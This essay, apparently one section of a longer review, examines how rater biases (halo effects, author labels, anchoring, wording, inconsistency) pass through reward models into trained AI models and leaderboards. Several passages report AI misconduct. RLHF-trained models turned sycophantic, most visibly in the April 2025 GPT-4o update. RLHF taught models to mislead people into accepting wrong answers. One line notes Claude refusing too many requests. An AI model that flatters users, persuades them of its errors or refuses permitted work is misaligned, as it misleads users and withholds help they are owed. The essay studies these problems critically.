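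Kim and colleagues define the halo effect more narrowly than usual. They count a change as a halo only if a statistical analysis can attribute all of it to how far the model's written reasons depart from the CV. This excludes some of the largest changes, such as the 2.57 points that a studio portrait added to GPT-4o-mini's total. The definition also relies on the model's account of its own reasons, which may be as unreliable as people's accounts of theirs. The change in the total is a simpler and probably better measure, since neither a studio portrait nor a hobby makes anyone a better software developer.

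The models' ratings of education changed less than their ratings of experience or communication in several of the tests. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the clear evidence about education in a CV. There were exceptions, such as LLaVA-OneVision 72B, which gave higher marks for education too.

### Whether the labels are to blame

Both experiments show that the models' answers change with the photograph, but neither traced this behaviour back to training data, so they don't establish that the models learned the attractiveness halo from human labels. Gulati and colleagues raise the possibility that models may come to treat looks as relevant when they train on images together with descriptions of people, and they cite research that found cognitive biases among people who label faces.

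A model could also have picked this up from several other sources. Captions and articles on the web may describe good-looking people in flattering terms, without anybody having rated a face. Advertisements show attractive people looking confident and successful. Raters who compared a model's answers during later training may have preferred the kinder description of a person in a picture. The seven models in *Beauty and the Bias* came from different developers and nearly all favoured the filtered faces, which suggests a widely shared source, though we can't tell which one from this result.

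An experiment could directly test the effect of the labels. A researcher would train two copies of one model on the same faces, the first with the original intelligence ratings and the second with ratings adjusted to remove their relationship with attractiveness. Both copies would then rate new people with and without the filter. If the filter raised the first copy's scores more than the second's, the labels would have caused the difference.

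## Stated authors, suggested labels, order and wording

In Landy and Sigall's essay experiment, a photograph of the supposed author changed the marks. Naming the author can also change a rating, as can showing the rater a label someone else has proposed or changing the order or wording of what the rater reads.

### The same medical advice under three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed all participants the same four short exchanges about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told a third that a doctor had written the answers, a third that an AI chatbot had, and the rest that a doctor and an AI had worked together. The last description was true, since ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them.

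In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers on seven-point scales. Those who saw the doctor's label rated them 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathic than those who saw the chatbot's label did. Both effects are small. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who saw the doctor's label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. A second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, found the same pattern, with gaps of at least 0.21 standard deviations. It also measured people's stated willingness to follow the advice, which the doctor's label raised by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

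Not all of this is clearly a bias. Someone who can't judge medical advice has good reason to care who gave it, just as a reader who can't check an answer may sensibly rely on "I am sure". The result for the joint label is harder to defend, because readers rated advice from a doctor and an AI no higher than advice from an AI alone. They may have suspected that the doctor would just approve whatever the chatbot wrote, but readers in the second study were told that the doctor had revised and supplemented the answers.

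The labels made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand. Reis and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't judge AI more negatively in general, which a halo effect would have led them to do. But a halo effect may have less influence on ease of understanding, which readers can judge directly, than on reliability, which they have to guess. The result therefore fits the weak form of the effect.

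The other exception was a chance to save a link to the fictitious service credited with the answers. In the second study, 19.3% of the doctor group, 18.5% of the chatbot group and 22.9% of the joint group saved it. With 410 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the doctor and chatbot groups is about five percentage points either way, so a modest penalty for the chatbot label could still exist. People may also save a link to a chatbot out of curiosity, without meaning to follow its advice.

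The clearest sign of a halo comes from a study of doctors rather than texts. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* asked 1,276 adults to rate a portrayed doctor. Three groups read that the doctor used AI, for administration, diagnosis or treatment respectively, and a control group read nothing about AI. Even administrative use lowered the average rating for empathy from 4.00 to 3.80, for trustworthiness from 3.88 to 3.66 and for competence from 3.85 to 3.71. If the four groups were about equal in size, the published margins of error imply gaps of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. Using software for paperwork is little evidence of a doctor's empathy, so the drop in that rating is hard to explain as a sensible inference. Use in treatment lowered the competence rating further, to 3.58, but a patient might reasonably worry about that use.

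The content of advice can matter as much as the label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations, such as going to hospital with chest discomfort. The rest was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible than either AI's. Whether the advice was surprising affected credibility about as much as the source did, and sometimes more, especially when the stakes were high. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent, so an average penalty for AI hides differences between readers.

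Both label experiments probably show larger effects than labels have in ordinary use. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who couldn't identify the source, and Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people for the same reason in their second study. Readers who don't notice a label are presumably unaffected by it.

Hiding the author can reverse the ranking of human and AI answers. Reis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who did not know who wrote the answers rated a language model's replies to patients as better and more empathic than those of human doctors. A dataset that mixes judgements made with and without a stated author would therefore combine two different measurements. Blinding raters is the obvious remedy. Researchers have also tested whether AI judges respond to prestigious names and earlier scores.

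### Confirming a label or choosing one

Raters who label data often see a proposed answer rather than an author's name. Deng and colleagues (2009) built ImageNet, a collection of photographs that became the standard test for image recognition, largely in this way. They took categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and searched the web for pictures of each one. They then asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether each picture contained the object.

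Suppose a search for "desk" finds a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. A worker asked whether the picture contains a desk correctly says yes, and "desk" becomes its label. A model that answers "computer keyboard" is also right, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. The worker isn't biased here, but a yes-or-no question about one label gives the worker no way to report that another label fits as well or better. It also makes similar categories easy to confuse, because a worker who sees only one breed's name may accept it for a dog of another breed.

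Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked new raters about several possible labels for each picture. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from more than one ImageNet category, and raters often accepted more than one label even for a single object. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) collected candidate labels from a range of image models and asked raters which of them applied. Recent gains in accuracy were considerably smaller on the new labels than on the old ones. The best models of the time also matched the new labels better than ImageNet's own labels did.

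These studies are good evidence that the confirmation procedure left out correct answers. They don't measure how much seeing a label changes a rater's belief, because the number of options also changed. The candidate labels in the second study were also suggestions, since they came from models, and a rater inclined to agree with whatever is on the screen may do so with eight labels as well as with one.

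### When a language model suggests the labels

Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value or label on a later judgement. To measure it, researchers need raters to do the same task with and without the suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. The workers could apply any of 20 labels to an excerpt, such as "vaccine hesitancy: mistrust or skepticism", or none. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in every version of the task.

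The control group saw no suggestions. Two groups saw a list of labels from GPT-4 below the excerpt, and one of those groups also saw a note that the list came from AI. A fourth group saw the form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, and with conversations from Boston.

The suggestions saved no time. Raters spent an average of 54.3 seconds on an excerpt without them, 78 with the list and 66.2 with the highlighted form. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time. These groups reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident, with small to medium effects, but they did no better or worse on simple comprehension questions about it.

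The raters' labels changed much more than their speed. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the crowd also applied, by how many of the five raters had to agree. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Raters who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
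| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling raters that the list came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found it, and they still adopted most of the suggestions. People mark AI medical advice down slightly, but this evidently doesn't stop them from using an AI's answer when it is in front of them.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the crowd's majority labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that match the crowd's with the share of the crowd's labels that the model found, and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 averaged .47 and Llama .44 against the unassisted labels. Each averaged .79 against labels from raters who had seen its own suggestions, although neither model had changed. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82.

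The less common label "basing decisions on data" shows how this happened. The majority applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with GPT-4's list on screen, and GPT-4's score rose from .36 to .81. These figures are consistent with GPT-4 having suggested the label for 18 excerpts, including all 4 that the unassisted crowd chose, and the assisted crowd having accepted 15 of the 18. A researcher counting motives for vaccination would find this one rare in the first set of labels and fairly common in the second.

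Without an expert reference, the experiment can't show which set is better. Someone choosing from 20 labels may easily miss one that applies, so the extra 11 could be omissions that GPT-4 helped people to correct. The two models' scores can't rule this out. Their labels agreed with each other at .62, about what we would expect (.79 × .79) if both were imperfect copies of one correct set and made unrelated mistakes.

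The strongest evidence of anchoring is that presentation seems to affect whether raters accept a suggestion. All five raters accepted a suggestion 38% of the time when it was already highlighted, compared with as little as 28% when it appeared in a list. The content was the same, so raters judging only the content should have accepted it equally often. Laziness may explain part of the difference, because leaving a highlighted answer alone takes less effort than selecting one.

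Even if the suggestions improved the labels, using those labels to test the model that made the suggestions would be unfair to its competitors. The model's correct answers and its plausible mistakes would both be more likely to become the standard. Raters would also agree with each other more because they all saw the same list, and this agreement would look like a sign of quality.

### Order and question format

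An earlier item or question can influence a rater without suggesting an answer. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had raters check 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each rater to one of five versions of the form, which differed in whether the two questions appeared together and which came first. The share of tweets marked as hateful or offensive differed between versions, and models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that raters' judgements also depended on the order of the items.

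Showing each rater the comments in a different order reduces the effect of order on the average rating. Suppose that a comment seems 5 points less offensive when it follows an extremely offensive one. If every rater sees the two in that order, the average will be 5 points too low, however many raters there are. If the comments are shuffled for each rater, only a few will see that comment right after the extreme one, so the average will hardly change.

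The way raters are asked to respond also matters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review older findings from survey research and the psychology of choice. People who choose option A over option B may still give B a higher score when they rate the two separately. If this happens with AI answers, preference labels and ratings from the same people could support different conclusions about which model is better. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can also greatly change the distribution of answers, because some people would otherwise invent an opinion. Few rating forms for AI answers offer that option, though a rater who hasn't checked when Curie won her prizes could use it.

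### Similar requests in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for effects of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created to study disagreement about harm. It contains 150 requests that someone might make to an AI system, and 100 raters each scored every request from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from their wording.

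| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The second and third pairs have similar values in the last column but would affect a dataset differently. The scores for the app moved in both directions and almost cancelled out, so a large panel would judge the two requests about equally harmful. The scores for the reactor moved mostly in one direction, which lowered the average by 14.9 points, and adding raters wouldn't remove that difference.

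It is less clear that the difference is a mistake. The first reactor request mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing the reaction, while the second mentions maximising power output. Both involve defeating safety systems, but a rater could reasonably find the first more suggestive of sabotage. One researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. The individual swings are also hard to interpret because nobody rated the same request twice. Some people might have changed their score by 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same.

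### Four kinds of answer

PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations that Chen and colleagues used to study length, contains exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored identical answers from the same model to the same request at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types and propose that developers treat each type differently.

A non-attitude is a score from someone who has no opinion. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, and would exclude such scores or give them less weight.

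A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54, and may have thought it balanced the first time and evasive the second. There were 14 cases of this type. These scores carry some information, but developers should interpret them cautiously and ask the question better.

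Another 4 cases were measurement artefacts, or errors in the rating itself. One model merely repeated the user's words and was rated 1 once and 47 another time, probably because the rater hadn't read the output carefully the second time. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.

In the one remaining case, a rater with a genuine but unsettled preference gave scores of 63 and 85 to an answer that agreed with a political statement. Ghafouri and colleagues would keep genuine preferences, including those people disagree on.

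We can't tell from these counts how common each type is in PRISM, because the researchers selected only inconsistent scores. They also classified the cases partly by subject, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Some of these may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants saw several models' answers side by side, and a plain "Hi there!" could deserve a high score next to a worse greeting and a low one next to a better one. The scores would then be sensible comparisons that look erratic without the alternatives.

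### What a consistency filter removes

If some scores are meaningless, removing the raters who gave them should improve the data. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and changes average ratings by 13.2 points. Their more detailed results suggest smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the difference between two halves of the raters, and the more consistent half gave the higher harm ratings. Dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

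The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The effect of the filter is the first result, 11.3%. The two results add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure but isn't the effect of any one filter.

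Even 11.3% would probably be an overestimate for most safety data, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline requests, on which verdicts are easy to reverse. Of its requests, 64% came from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Dropping half the raters at random would also reverse some verdicts, and it would be useful to know how many.

The definition of "inconsistent" is a deeper problem. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance of random samples of the same size from that rater's scores. They treated a high ratio as inconsistency.

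This measure can penalise raters for distinguishing between requests on the same topic. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a safety question to a demand for graphic instructions. One rater scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, with a variance of 14. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 800. If random selections of either rater's scores have a variance of 900, the ratios are about 0.02 and 0.89. The second rater looks far less consistent, although she may have judged the requests more carefully and might give the same scores a week later.

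The example may also help explain why more severe raters were more consistent. Raters' average harm scores correlated at −.65 with their inconsistency ratios, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. But someone who rates nearly everything in a dangerous-sounding theme close to 100 has much less room to vary than someone who excuses the milder requests. Part of the correlation could therefore come from how the study measured consistency, and a filter based on the ratio would tend to remove people who think that context can make a request acceptable.

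Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms is linked to differences between raters. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while men and more educated or liberal raters gave lower ones. These and other traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests accounted for 27.3%.

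Ghafouri and colleagues found that similar traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, which is some evidence that the filter wouldn't mainly remove one demographic group. It is weaker evidence that the filter preserves real disagreement, because most differences of opinion about harm have little to do with the traits that either team measured. The raters it removes are, on average, 13 points more permissive than those it keeps. Researchers would have to ask them the same questions again to learn whether they hold that view or just score carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions in future datasets, and say it is still unknown whether filtering improves reward models.

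### The rater's state of mind

The work itself could also change how a rater answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional sympathy. They have no direct evidence from people who compare AI answers, so they argue from research and reporting on content moderators, who often work under severe strain and sometimes for the same kinds of contractor as raters.

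Their reasoning about averages is sound if the premise is true. If raters are under strain when they produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more sympathetic answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't reduce that increase. If raters who share a workplace also make similar errors, a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. With an assumed correlation of .1 among groups of 200 colleagues, 1,000 raters would provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for preference labels.

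Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of finished models with 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. It would measure how soon an answer offers sympathy, how often it qualifies that sympathy and how quickly it turns to advice. They predict that models shaped by strained raters would be unusually sympathetic in response to distress but not to neutral questions. But a company could produce the same pattern on purpose, and rested raters may also prefer sympathy in replies to someone who is grieving. The planned pilot would only check that the measurements work. It would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, which was trained with preference ratings from GPT-4o.

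A more direct test is their first prediction, that a rater's preference for unconditional sympathy grows with the time she has spent on distressing material. Only the companies that collect preference labels have the records to check this, and they would also need to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks raters receive.

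## How rating errors pass into trained models and leaderboards

When a rater prefers the more sympathetic or more polished of two answers, that choice becomes one line in a dataset. Developers fit a formula to many thousands of these choices, then train a language model to produce answers that score well under it. Leaderboards apply the same formula to users' votes. At every step, a preference that raters share counts as evidence of quality.

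### From choices to scores

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

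Suppose raters choose as if score = quality + 0.5 × style, where style includes length, layout and confident wording. If two equally good answers differ by one unit of style, their scores differ by 0.5, and raters prefer the more stylish one 62% of the time. On the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, this preference equals a lead of 0.5 × 400 / ln 10, or about 87 points.

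Developers can't collect votes on every answer a model might write, so they train a reward model to predict the scores. For each preference label, training minimises −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). A reward model that scored only quality would predict an even split for the two answers above, and its average loss on them would be 0.693. One that also gave style its weight of 0.5 would predict a 62 to 38 split, and its average loss would be 0.663. Training therefore favours the reward model that copies the raters' error, and collecting more labels makes it copy that error more precisely.

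If unstable preferences made a fifth of the labels as random as coin flips, a unit of quality would appear to be worth about 0.78 instead of 1, and a unit of style about 0.40 instead of 0.5. The scores would be closer together, but style would still count about half as much as quality.

### What happens when a model is trained on the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers to a request and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is quality plus half of style, and the two are independent and normally distributed among the answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.97 points. Higher quality accounts for 1.58 of those points, and style, which is 0.79 above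 its mean, adds the other 0.39.

Choosing answers by their actual quality would have raised quality by 1.77, so the raters' error reduces the possible improvement by about 11%. It also makes the chosen answers noticeably more stylish.

More of the possible quality gain is lost when the answers are closer in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.5 and nothing else changes, the highest-scoring of 16 answers gains 0.62 in quality, out of a possible 0.88, and 1.25 in style. We might expect this with a strong model on easy requests, where most answers are about equally good and differ mainly in style.

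Developers who use RLHF commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the first version of the example, such a penalty reduces both gains but keeps the gain in quality twice as large as the gain in style. A larger risk is that training produces answers unlike any the raters saw. For instance, a reward model trained on answers of moderate length might keep rewarding length well beyond the point where Hosking and colleagues' raters stopped rewarding it.

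### Agreeable answers and convincing mistakes

Raters can also reward an answer for agreeing with them. Li and colleagues analysed Chatbot Arena votes and found that, in 388 requests where the user expressed an opinion, users most preferred answers that supported their stance. In casual conversation and questions of value, correcting the user's mistakes was among the three properties they liked least. A user who asks for help defending an opinion has good reason to prefer an answer that provides it, but disliking a correction is harder to justify.

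Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how this preference gets into reward models. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In human preference data, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. These results are evidence that the preference passes from human ratings to reward models and then to the optimised answers, although models could also learn sycophancy from their training text before anyone rates their answers.

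In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge the work of models before and after RLHF, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that the models' work was correct, but no better at getting it right. People also accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF.

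Approval can rise without any gain in accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve of 65% overall. After training, the model is still right half the time but argues more persuasively, and raters now accept 60% of its wrong answers. Approval rises to 75%. A developer who tracked only approval would see a ten-point improvement, while users would miss more of the model's mistakes.

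### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

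The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several small changes to the reward can together make training encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores −0.3 on the main reward and +0.5 on users' clicks. If clicks have a weight of 10% and the main reward has the rest, the total is −0.22, and training discourages flattery. Raising the weight of clicks to 25% still leaves the total at −0.10. A second increase of the same size brings the weight to 40% and the total to +0.02, so training starts to encourage flattery. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

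OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the mistake. Scores on its standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, so it was a poor check on a model that had just learned from clicks. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too.

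OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can hide a problem, because the company admits that its own measures looked favourable. It is weaker evidence that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were the main cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training the same model without the new reward. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still describes the feedback as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

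### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena) uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model the single score that best explains its wins and losses against the others. If a model habitually writes longer answers and voters prefer long answers, the extra wins raise its score.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains style control, an adjustment by the group that ran the site at the time. It adds style terms to the formula:

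P(A beats B) = logistic(score A − score B + coefficient × difference in style)

The full version has four such terms, one each for length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against 500 gives a difference of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. It then puts the four features on a common scale. The regression estimates the scores and coefficients together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the scores.

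The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, as is usual with this kind of scaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than one from an equally strong model would win about 56% of the time. That is worth about 43 Elo points, half as much as style in the worked example, while the same difference in lists is worth about 5.

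Some models' ranks changed considerably:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The table gives ranks for all requests. Several models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a fall of several places may reflect a small change in score. The results also depend on which features LMSYS included. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS adjusted for layout alone, but six when it also adjusted for length. The coefficient for lists was 0.031 with length in the regression and 0.111 without it, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

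Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examines individual votes in contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and finds that both style and substance contributed to GPT-4o-mini's high rank. GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, while Claude tended to refuse too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not for the refusals. That seems right, since a user who receives no answer has a genuine complaint.

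### When an adjustment removes real quality

The main objection to style control is that longer answers may win because they are better. Suppose voters care only about quality, but an answer one unit longer tends to be 0.25 better because it includes more of the working. The regression would still give length a coefficient of about 0.25. A model that always showed its working, and so wrote answers one unit longer than average, would lose about 43 Elo points that it had earned.

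That coefficient is almost the same as the one LMSYS found, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether the real one reflects bias, quality or both. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that on a reasoning question, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and more accurate. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Steyvers and colleagues' results on the length of explanations are some evidence of bias, but they come from different tasks, so we can't use them to work out what share of the 0.249 to remove.

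Adjusting for position is much safer. In March 2026, Arena began to turn some ordinary chats into side-by-side comparisons partway through, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the model on the left. If the site assigns sides at random, the left-hand model is no better on average, so adjusting for position removes only bias. Users also favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena has adjusted for that too since May 2026, but it is less clear that this preference is a bias. Users may like a familiar style, or a related model may continue the conversation better.

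An adjustment can also leave bias in the scores, because it covers only the features that someone has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added emoji count and tone to the adjustment. A language model classified the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw figure also reflects every other difference between the models. The coefficients suggest that tone has a much smaller effect. They were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji coefficient was practically zero (−0.004).

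Tone is sometimes part of what the user wants. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, and Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me". An adjustment that treated tone as irrelevant to quality would partly penalise a model for doing what the user asked.

The coefficient for length had barely changed since August 2024, although the site had added many new models. The two regressions included different features, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that voters had stopped preferring longer answers.

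### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard that uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline model. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with the baseline's answers. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

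"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of each request. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. The length term flattens out for large differences, so going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000. A model compared with itself still gets exactly 50%, as it should.

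To test the adjustment, they told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

A one-sentence instruction about how concise or detailed to be could change GPT-4 Turbo's unadjusted win rate by 41 points. Adjusting for answer length cut this to about 10. The remaining difference may be bias that the adjustment missed, but it may also reflect useful information that concise answers leave out.

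The adjustment helped models that wrote briefly. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a version of Mistral whose answers were more than twice as long fell 8. The largest falls were among openly available models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length, though the same pattern could arise unintentionally.

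The adjusted ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking didn't control for style at that time, so a closer match is evidence that the adjusted score predicts users' votes better, but not that it measures quality without a bias towards length.

Adjusting win rates for answer length can create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. These answers had a win rate of 3.7% before adjustment. A simple length adjustment raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the bad answers' losses to their shortness. Limiting how much the length term could explain lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted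 figure.

A developer could exploit other things besides length. Li and colleagues made a model's answers match the judge's preferences more or less closely, which changed scores on the second version of AlpacaEval by up to 31.94 points. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so a higher score on a leaderboard that uses AI judges doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

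### Meta's Arena version of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and reported a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the public version noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena.

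Meta had described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and added the version that anyone could download, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

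The gap between the two versions suggests that tuning for voters can greatly raise a model's rank. We don't know how much of the gain came from style, because Meta may have changed other things too. The experimental version fell in the ranking when LMArena adjusted for style and tone, so those features probably explain part of the gain. Emojis may have mostly accompanied other features that won votes, since their own coefficient was close to zero.

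LMArena's policy of September 2025 lists only models that are available to the public. Companies can still test several private versions of a model before release, but LMArena marks any score from that period as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. New votes would remove the advantage of picking a version that scored well by luck. After 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 11 Elo points, so the luckiest of 16 equally good versions would score about 19 points too high on average. But new votes wouldn't remove an advantage that came from choosing the version with the most appealing style, because the new voters would have much the same tastes as the old ones.

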